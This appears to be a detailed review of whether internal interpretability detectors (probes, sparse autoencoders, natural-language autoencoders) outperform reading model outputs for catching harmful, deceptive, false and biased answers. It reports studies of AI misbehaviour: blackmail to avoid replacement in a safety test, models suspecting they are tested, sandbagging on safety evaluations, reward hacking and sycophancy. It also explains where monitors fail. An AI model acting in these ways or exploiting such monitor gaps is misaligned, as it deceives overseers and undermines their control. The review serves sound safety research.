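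NLAs can also miss things. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and has the opportunity to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected any such suspicion. One reason is that the researchers had the NLA describe only 50 random tokens from each response, out of thousands. But the suspicion didn't appear even in the descriptions of tokens right next to where the model had written it. An auditor who relied on the NLA would have missed suspicions stated in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think that a model may contain information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor, and that an NLA built from that model might not be able to express it either.

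### Can anyone check a detector for unknown flaws?

Researchers test internal detectors against behaviour they already know about, so a detector's record covers only the kinds of failure that people can recognise or produce. If that record is all anyone knows about the detector, the detector seems to have the same limits as the output tests it was meant to improve on.

If a deception detector catches all 3,000 lies in a test set, the calculation for rare failures gives 95% confidence that it misses at most about one lie in 1,000, but only for lies like those in the set. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases and still miss strategic deception.

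The objection is right about what a test score proves, but a detector can still be useful beyond the cases used to test it. Doctors can check a blood test on patients with obvious symptoms and then use it on people without any, as long as the disease leaves the same trace in the blood before symptoms appear. A deception probe could work the same way if lies that nobody can recognise from the text leave the same trace in the model as obvious ones. A high score on obvious lies doesn't show whether the traces match, which depends on the model.

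Developing a detector without training on labelled examples doesn't solve the problem either. Shone and Dunlap did this by picking out single neurons that respond to harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled text, and the researchers still needed texts they knew to be harmful or harmless to test this. A proof from the weights avoids the problem because it doesn't extrapolate from examples, but so far such proofs have worked only for tiny networks.

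A better reply is that different methods can confirm one another even when nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't know whether a model really believed it was being tested. Instead, they changed things that ought to affect such a belief and checked whether the NLA's results changed accordingly:

- They compared tests with real use. The NLA reported awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. It reported awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
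- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The NLA's reports rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. Reported awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Each result has another possible explanation. An NLA that reacted only to exam-like wording would also produce higher awareness rates in tests than in real use, and lower rates after the rewriting. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged but adds the idea of a test directly to the activations, so it mainly shows that the NLA can detect the idea when it is there. Together, the results make it likely that the NLA picks up something real, but they don't show how much. The researchers warn that a reported rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model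 believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

A second method adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as with Butler and Finelli's voting programs. SAEs and NLAs are probably not very independent, because both learn by reconstructing activations and can leave out anything that contributes little to the variance. A linear probe is trained to find one particular property, however small its share of the variance, so combining a probe with either method adds more than combining the two with each other. Output tests and records of the training data differ even more from all three.

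Agreement between methods is also better evidence that a model has a hidden objective than that it lacks one. If an NLA, a probe and a suspicious answer all point to the same objective, they are unlikely all to be wrong in the same way. But a model may still have a hidden objective when the NLA and the probe find nothing and its answers look normal, because the objective may be of a kind that all three checks miss.

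### Where the four positions disagree

Experiments can settle some of the disagreement about output tests and internal inspection. Supporters of inspection expect internal detectors to catch harmful or deceptive answers that a careful reader of the same text would miss. If a careful reader does just as well, developers have much less reason to accept the blind spots of internal tools. Experiments can also test whether auditors find more unknown flaws with access to a model's internals than they do through skilled questioning alone. Developers have already inspected some models before release, and their reports can show whether they learned anything from this that they hadn't already learned from the models' outputs.

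## Harmful and deceptive outputs: do internal detectors beat reading the text?

A model computes its activations from the text it is given, so a detector that reads activations gets no more information about the conversation than one that reads the text, but it can get information about the model. This shouldn't matter much for harmful answers, because instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whichever model writes them, and a good enough reader will recognise them. It matters more for deception, because a lie and an honest mistake can read the same. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a lie if the model represents the capital as Canberra and an honest mistake if it doesn't.

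### Harmful content

Detectors that read the text seem to identify harmful content more accurately than internal ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that probes on their own are less accurate than a second language model that reads the conversation. Developers still use probes because they are fast and need little computation. The second model has to process all the text again, while a probe only multiplies activations that the first model has already computed. A probe can therefore run at every token and raise an alarm halfway through an answer. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also cites research in which probes often detected problems earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers.

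Many developers therefore use both: a probe screens every conversation, and a language model reads the ones it flags. The second check matters because harmful conversations are rare, so most of the probe's flags can be false alarms. If 100 in a million conversations are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,100 conversations, of which only 95 are harmful. For half the flagged conversations to be harmful, the probe would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless ones.

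A text monitor that checks only the conversations the probe flags processes just 1% of the traffic. If it has the same error rates as the probe and the two make errors independently, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless conversations remain flagged, so nearly half of the final alarms are real. It is doubtful that the errors are independent, though, because a thriller in which a chemist explains a poisoning could cause a false alarm in both.

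Published scores can hide this problem. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports on small classifiers that read the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 scores were 99%, 83% and 84% on three test sets of harmful content. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real, with recall R, the share of harmful cases caught:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The probe from the example would have an F1 score of about 97% on a test set that is half harmful, but only about 2% in traffic with one harmful conversation in 10,000.

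### Unfamiliar requests

Nobody can train a detector on jailbreaks that attackers haven't invented yet, so its performance on unfamiliar data matters most. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this, in which they trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model, to recognise harmful intent in a user's request, whether or not the model refused it. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests using four jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

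That is an impressive result for such a simple method, but it doesn't show that probes beat reading the text, because Smith and colleagues compared activation-based detectors only with one another. A careful person could probably sort most of these prompts too. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 can raise many false alarms, since it can rank one in every 1,000 harmless prompts above all the harmful ones. A developer screening a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, would then get about 1,000 false alarms before catching a single harmful prompt.

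Probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A single feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

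Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on reconstructed activations rather than the originals, its AUROC fell by only about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that the probe needed for new cases.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the most successful features responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could do well without recognising harm. The researchers corrected the data before training the final probes, so the linear probe's score partly depends on what the SAE revealed. A detector trained on the uncorrected data might have scored just as well on test data with the same flaw. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites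 evidence that even a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 need not be identifying malicious content. It also cites a case where using a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 to intervene in agents' work made them less successful.

### Are features better than plain probes?

The DeepMind experiment covered one task, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with other classifiers on 113 tasks, such as telling front-page headlines from other headlines. For each task, they tried five standard methods on a model's activations and kept the one that did best on a validation set. When they added SAE probes to the options, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples fell slightly.

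SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. An auditor who read the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in both languages.

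These results seem to contradict an earlier report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that SAE features could compete with raw activations for detecting bioweapons-related content. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the earlier comparison favored SAE features. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

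They did find a case where a feature was clearly better. Three language models voted on a sample of sentences from a well-known grammar dataset and disagreed with a quarter of the sample's labels. On sentences with wrong labels, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels. The SAE had learned this feature without any labels, so the errors had less chance to affect it. This could be useful for safety work, where people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

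The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputes what such comparisons show about SAEs, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than ordinary probes. Marks adds that a linear probe used only to classify involves no understanding of the model, so its success suggests that understanding is less necessary than people thought. Marks expects understanding to matter where data can't separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model that says what it believes and one that says what its user believes give the same answers whenever the beliefs agree. A probe trained on those answers can't tell the two models apart, but someone who recognised the relevant features might. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that this would come up much, because with enough effort developers could create examples where the beliefs differ.

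Shone and Dunlap built detectors that each use a single neuron. An AI agent or a simple search chose each neuron based on the texts that activate it and what it adds to the model's output. Trained classifiers usually did better, so these detectors give no reason to expect an advantage over a good text reader.

### Lies

The most cited evidence that activations reveal deception comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose linear probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and tests it more widely. To train the probe, the researcher tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then feeds it a simple statement, such as one about blue whales, as if the model had written it. The statement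 is the same in both cases, so the probe has to learn what the instruction changed in the activations. Leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from simply learning whether the statement is true.

Natarajan and colleagues ran this probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC averaged only 0.689. On deliberate underperformance it was 0.518, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Model size may partly explain the difference from the earlier result, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a much larger model.

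The probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.984, on a test in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie. Lies are also easiest to catch by reading the text in that test, because the instruction is in the prompt. The probe did worst on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say something false. Its AUROC there was 0.374, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flagged the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

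To see whether better training would help, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, compared with less than 3% each for the facts and the layer. They therefore wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing and concealment, along with others that varied the wording. The three ways of choosing a probe gave these average AUROCs:

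| Choice of probe | Average AUROC on ten test sets |
|---|---|
| The original honest/deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| The best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each test set, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

An auditor can't choose a probe after seeing the results, so 0.797 is closer to an upper limit than to the score an auditor should expect. Knowing the kind of deception in advance does help, though an auditor looking for unknown problems wouldn't know it. On artificial test sets for each of the 16 kinds, the matching probe beat the original in 12 cases.

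Probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the activations contain information that separates deceptive answers from honest ones. Some of that information may be unrelated to lying, because the two groups can also differ in their prompts or wording. Still, the gap between 0.993 and 0.689 shows how much a detector's score depends on having labelled examples of the kind of lie it has to catch.

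None of these figures measures what a probe adds for someone who can also read the text. To measure that, researchers must compare a text monitor alone with the same monitor plus a probe. Even a weak probe could help. If a text monitor catches 80 of 100 lies and a probe catches only 50, including 15 that the monitor missed, together they catch 95. Parrack and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with the honest/deceptive probes. Natarajan and colleagues recount that Parrack's team also confirmed that these probes often mistake fiction and role-play for deception, so adding one can raise more false alarms as well as catch more lies.

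### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a good test for internal detectors because a successful shortcut may look like an honest solution. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes for reward hacking in three of the most capable open models. Its researchers used simple made-up code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. They report that the probes caught hacks that language models reading the chain of thought had missed, and worked well on data unlike the training examples.

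To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another was about a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images. Neither resembles the training code, which suggests the direction represents something like gaming a measure. But it evidently also responds when a model only reads about cheating, so it might set off an alarm when a model is discussing a shortcut or deciding against one.

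A probe that catches hacks a text monitor missed is a useful addition to the monitor. It would be better than the monitor only if it missed fewer hacks overall at the same rate of false alarms. Using both could be valuable as chains of thought become less informative, a change OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

False alarms are also a much smaller problem with reward hacking than with harmful conversations, because reward hacking is so common. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. If half of runs contain hacks, and a probe catches 95% of them with a 1% false positive rate, 99% of its alarms are correct. The rates are high partly because the definition of hacking is broad, and can include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorised solution.

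### Moving a detector to a new model

Unlike a text monitor, which can read any model's answers, a probe is a direction in one model's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers had not systematically tested whether probes remain reliable after routine updates. This gap matters to a developer about to release a new model, who may have good probes only for the old one.

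Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, propose describing each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For activations u and v, the angle is

arccos(u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖)).

Suppose an activation in one model is (1, 0) and an anchor is (1, 1), so they are 45 degrees apart. A second model might store the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (0, 1) and (−1, 1). A probe that reads the raw numbers would fail on the second model, but the angle is still 45 degrees. Each model only has to process the same anchors once, and the developer needs no labelled examples from the second model.

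The tests covered six open models and two sets of prompts, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, with 600 anchors for each. On BeaverTails, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.965 when used on the model it was trained on, and an angle-based probe had 0.949. Angle-based probes moved from another model scored 0.864. The corresponding figures on Toxic-chat were 0.886, 0.875 and 0.836. Angle-based probes also held up better than ordinary ones when a model was updated. But moving a probe sometimes failed even though a probe trained on the new model would have worked, and a developer without labelled examples might not notice the failure.

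This experiment can't show that activations are better than text either, because the labels came from Llama Guard, a language model that reads the prompt and the answer and judges whether they are safe. A probe could get a perfect score only by agreeing with Llama Guard every time.

### Catching a bad output is different from ruling it out

Before release, a developer can run any of these detectors only on its test conversations, so even a perfect detector would miss a dangerous answer too rare to appear among them.

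Better detectors make each test more informative. If a text monitor misses half of all lies and a probe catches half of the lies it misses, the two together catch 75%. The developer then needs a third fewer tests for the same chance of catching a lie, but the tests still have to include the situations in which the model lies.

To predict failures, a detector would have to use the model's activations on ordinary inputs to determine what it will do on different ones. These experiments didn't test for that. Smith and colleagues' probe comes closest in one respect, since it recognises a harmful request before the model has answered. But it flags the request whether the model goes on to refuse or comply, so it provides information about the user's intentions but hardly any about what the model will do.

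The developer can also release the model with a detector attached and make a claim about the two together. In a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the probe from the earlier example would let only 5 harmful ones through but raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a text monitor reread the flagged conversations, false alarms would fall to about 100, but about 10 harmful conversations would get through. Companies already use probes to limit misuse of the models they offer to the public. The claim depends on the detector keeping its catch rate against users who try to evade it. It doesn't cover a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run that model without the detector.

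## False outputs: does a model represent what is true?

Suppose someone asks a language model where Barack Obama was born, and it answers "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". An internal detector that flags this answer might be responding to its falsehood, to the model's uncertainty, or to a conflict between the answer and what the model represents as true.

Activations can show uncertainty or such a conflict, since both are facts about the model. But they can show that "Chicago" is false only if the model has learned that the correct answer is "Honolulu".

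### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false can learn people's errors along with the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method takes a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions. From each activation, the researchers subtract the average for all the "Yes" or all the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply learn which word came last. The probe then turns the two activations into probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that each version is true. Training minimises

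(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. Two probabilities of 0.5 also add up to 1, so the second term penalises such uninformative pairs. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

On ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the real question. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the models they tried, but this model seems to have represented one answer while outputting another.

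Swapping p₊ and p₋ for every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which side is "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has a more serious flaw. A probe can minimize it by tracking any division of questions into two groups, such as those with an even number of letters and those with an odd number. If the probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for the even questions, and the reverse for the odd ones, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, so this probe does as well as a perfect truth probe.

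The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, the probe had to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review, and the probes learned her opinion.

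Text ending in "Banana" is artificial, but real chatbot conversations are full of users' opinions. A probe that finds the most prominent yes-or-no pattern in the activations could easily detect whether the user agrees with a statement rather than whether the statement is true.

### Truth probes with labels

Labels rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but not other patterns that accompany truth in the training examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to recognise true statements in 2023, and how Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated statements.

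Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of 32 onward, the probes separated true sentences of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But on sentences with "not", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences higher than true ones. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would make the same mistake, because "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true although the two don't match. In the middle layers, the probes handled both kinds of sentence, which suggests that the model computes something closer to truth there.

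Probes for truth work mainly on facts the model can recall. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which require the same kind of knowledge as simple facts about cities, plus a count. Probes for these statements became accurate only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to them. This seriously limits what an auditor can detect, because a false conclusion in a long answer often comes from combining true facts wrongly.

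A model may say something it doesn't believe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions and empirical facts to facts about fictional worlds. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They asked the model science or maths questions, asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to that answer. On these cases, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

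This should be a good case for looking inside the model, because it had just given a different answer to the same question. But the opinion of a user with a PhD in the subject is some reason to change an answer, so a switch may not be a lie. The label is based on the answer the model gave without the user's opinion, which may differ from what the model represents as true after reading that opinion.

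Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets, including sycophancy, and it did well on each. A general direction therefore exists, but finding it required labelled examples of the difficult cases. Steering along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, whereas steering along directions for particular kinds of truth strengthened it, so the model may make little use of the general direction. Ordinary chat training also seems to make detection harder. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before chat training and 0.62 after it.

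If two explanations fit all the data, as in Marks's example of the user's beliefs, more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained only on cases where the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give can fail when the two differ, even though the truth can still be read from the activations.

### Detecting uncertainty

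Uncertainty is an easier target, and testers can measure it without looking inside. Semantic entropy is a method that samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times where a little-known person was born. The model answers Portland six times in various wordings, Seattle three times and Denver once. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten answers that all mean Portland would give 0, and ten different cities would give 2.30. Without grouping by meaning, "Portland" and "She was born in Portland, Oregon" would count as disagreement. High entropy doesn't always mean an error, because a request to name any French city should produce a variety of answers.

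Internal detectors can do better than this, at least for invented details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations while a model writes. (A hallucination is a plausible but false statement.) They had models write long factual answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each detail as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and a detail gets the highest score of any of its tokens. These are the AUROCs for semantic entropy and for the linear probes:

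| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: semantic entropy | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.3-70B: semantic entropy | Llama-3.3-70B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Maths problems | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The probes do clearly better on long answers. On short answers from the smaller model the difference is small, and an even simpler output measure, the spread of the model's probabilities for the next token, scored 0.94 and beat the linear probe. The maths result is interesting because the probes' training included no labelled maths problems.

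The probes also take far less computation to run. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and comparing their meanings adds more. For a 70-billion-parameter model whose activations have 8,192 numbers, a linear probe adds less than a millionth to the arithmetic for each token. Most of the effort goes into training the probe, which takes about 25,000 labelled answers. Semantic entropy needs no labels, so the comparison in the table isn't quite even. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, their labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

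The probe's advantage seems to come mostly from information that any capable model could get by reading the answer, not from access to the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues had one model read another model's answers and applied a probe to the reading model's activations. For probes that also slightly adjust the reading model's weights, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for a probe on the model that wrote the answers. Probes on larger models did better, and answers from larger models were harder to check, probably because a smaller model doesn't know some of the facts in them, which is the same limit as with "Honolulu".

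Even the best of these probes is not accurate enough to rely on. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught about 70% of the invented details in long answers. In a report with 100 names, dates and citations, 20 of them invented, it would flag 14 of the invented ones, miss the other 6, and wrongly flag 8 real ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a probe's score got too high and having it say "I don't know" instead. When this reduced false answers meaningfully, they also lost about half of the correct ones.

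The probes also target details that don't exist or don't belong, but many false statements connect real things wrongly. For example, "Obama was born in Chicago" is false, even though Obama and Chicago are both real and he did live there.

### Confident mistakes

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether that thing is true. Because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training data, a model can answer "Chicago" both when asked where Obama studied, which is correct, and when asked where he was born, which is wrong. The two computations may look much the same.

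They tested this by having Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 sentences about facts from the database Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person or thing in question and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed more than was average for correct answers, the researchers took the error to come from a learned association. There were 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others. They then trained detectors to tell each group from correct answers:

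| Detector | AUROC, errors without an association | AUROC, errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer (output only) | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Some of this resemblance follows from how the researchers formed the groups, since they picked out errors that resembled correct answers on one internal measure. But these errors also resembled correct answers on measures the researchers hadn't used for sorting, such as how strongly the model represented the subject. The experiment covers single-fact completions by small models, and larger models may behave differently.

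Semantic entropy should fail here as well, because a model that has learned "Chicago" may answer "Chicago" all ten times and get an entropy of zero. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods did struggle with these errors. The internal probe does somewhat better than guessing.

Errors from associations were also more common on popular subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed group of Wikipedia subjects and 1% of answers about the least-viewed, so detectors are weakest on the topics people probably ask about most. Training also worked less well on these errors. After training to decline the kind of question it had got wrong, the model declined 82% of new questions where it had no association to draw on, but only 33% where its errors came from associations. Knowing which kind of error is more common would help a developer decide whether to try such training,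 and this is hard to tell from output tests alone.

### How often current models guess

For a developer who wants to know how often a model gives false answers, the direct approach is to ask it questions with known answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, does this with difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, there are 3,000 of them. The firm reports accuracy and also a "hallucination rate":

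wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is thus the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Rates vary widely between leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

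Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, leaving about 1,260 that it didn't. With that many questions, the random error on its 11% figure is about two percentage points. A behavior this common is easy to measure from outputs, unlike a failure that happens once in a million queries.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters had a rate of 8%, lower than almost all the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) was 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Argon answered about 2% of all questions wrongly, but 48% correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

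The rates also change quickly. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 86% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although on an earlier version of the questions. And the rates depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its GPT-6 Astra announcement from 4.2% to 2% on the day it released the model. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model, so the two figures must describe quite different things. A developer can't quote either as the rate at which users will receive false answers.

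The benchmark also doesn't show why an answer was wrong. Artificial Analysis describes its rate as a tendency to guess, but a model that repeats a falsehood it has learned isn't guessing. Activations could help to distinguish guesses from learned falsehoods.

### Could internals predict the rate?

An internal measure would be more impressive if it could predict a model's error rate before anyone graded its answers. The probes in these experiments only score single statements. Predicting the rate would require knowing how clearly the activations mark a question as one the model can't answer, and how strong that mark has to be before the model declines. Two models could recognise the gaps in their knowledge equally well and still have error rates of 4% and 59%, if training taught the first to decline and the second to try anyway.

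Obeso and colleagues cite research that found features indicating whether a model recognises a name, which influence whether it answers or declines. A forecast could build on these features, but it would also have to account for how the model is run. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% with medium reasoning effort and 11% with high effort, so a single number for the model would be wrong for at least one of these settings.

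A tester has to run the questions through the model to obtain the activations, and reading the answers then takes little extra work, so an internal forecast would save work only in the grading. It would therefore be most useful for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as those in current research. Before trusting it on those questions, a developer would want to see it predict how often new models give false answers to questions that people can grade.

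## Biased outputs: do internal measures predict unequal treatment?

An auditor can test a hiring model for bias by changing the name on each application and comparing the decisions. The auditor can also look inside the model for associations, for example between women's names and family life. The two methods can give different results, because a model may contain a stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions. An internal measure could replace the output test only if models with stronger associations also treated people more unequally.

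### Measuring bias from outside and from inside

Suppose an auditor runs such a paired-input test on 1,000 résumés, giving each one to the model once with a woman's name and once with a man's:

| The model would interview | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 300 |
| Only the woman | 40 |
| Only the man | 20 |
| Neither | 640 |

The interview rate is 34% for women and 32% for men, a gap of 2 percentage points. Only the 60 pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap, and they split 40 to 20 in favor of women. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The true gap is probably between 0.5 and 3.5 points. Without pairing, the auditor would need about seven times as many résumés for the same precision.

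An average gap can hide unequal treatment. If 30 of the 60 pairs favoured the woman and 30 favoured the man, the gap would be zero, although the name might still have affected the outcome in some pairs.

The oldest internal scores come from word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. One score for a word w is w·(he − she), where each word stands for its list. A positive score means w leans towards "he". Another score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares a word's average similarity to two sets of words. If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.35 to female words and 0.15 to male words, it leans female by 0.20. WEAT then compares these differences between groups of words, such as career words and family words. In current models, researchers can instead compare the average activations for two groups of names.

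### Warnings from word embeddings

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from embeddings. One sets every neutral word's score on the gender direction to zero. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single number, which users then drop. Both methods greatly reduced the bias score.

Gonen and Goldberg then took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had a program, given no information about gender, sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words after the first method and 85.6% after the second, compared with about 50% for guessing. A score of zero therefore showed only that the bias was gone from one direction. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

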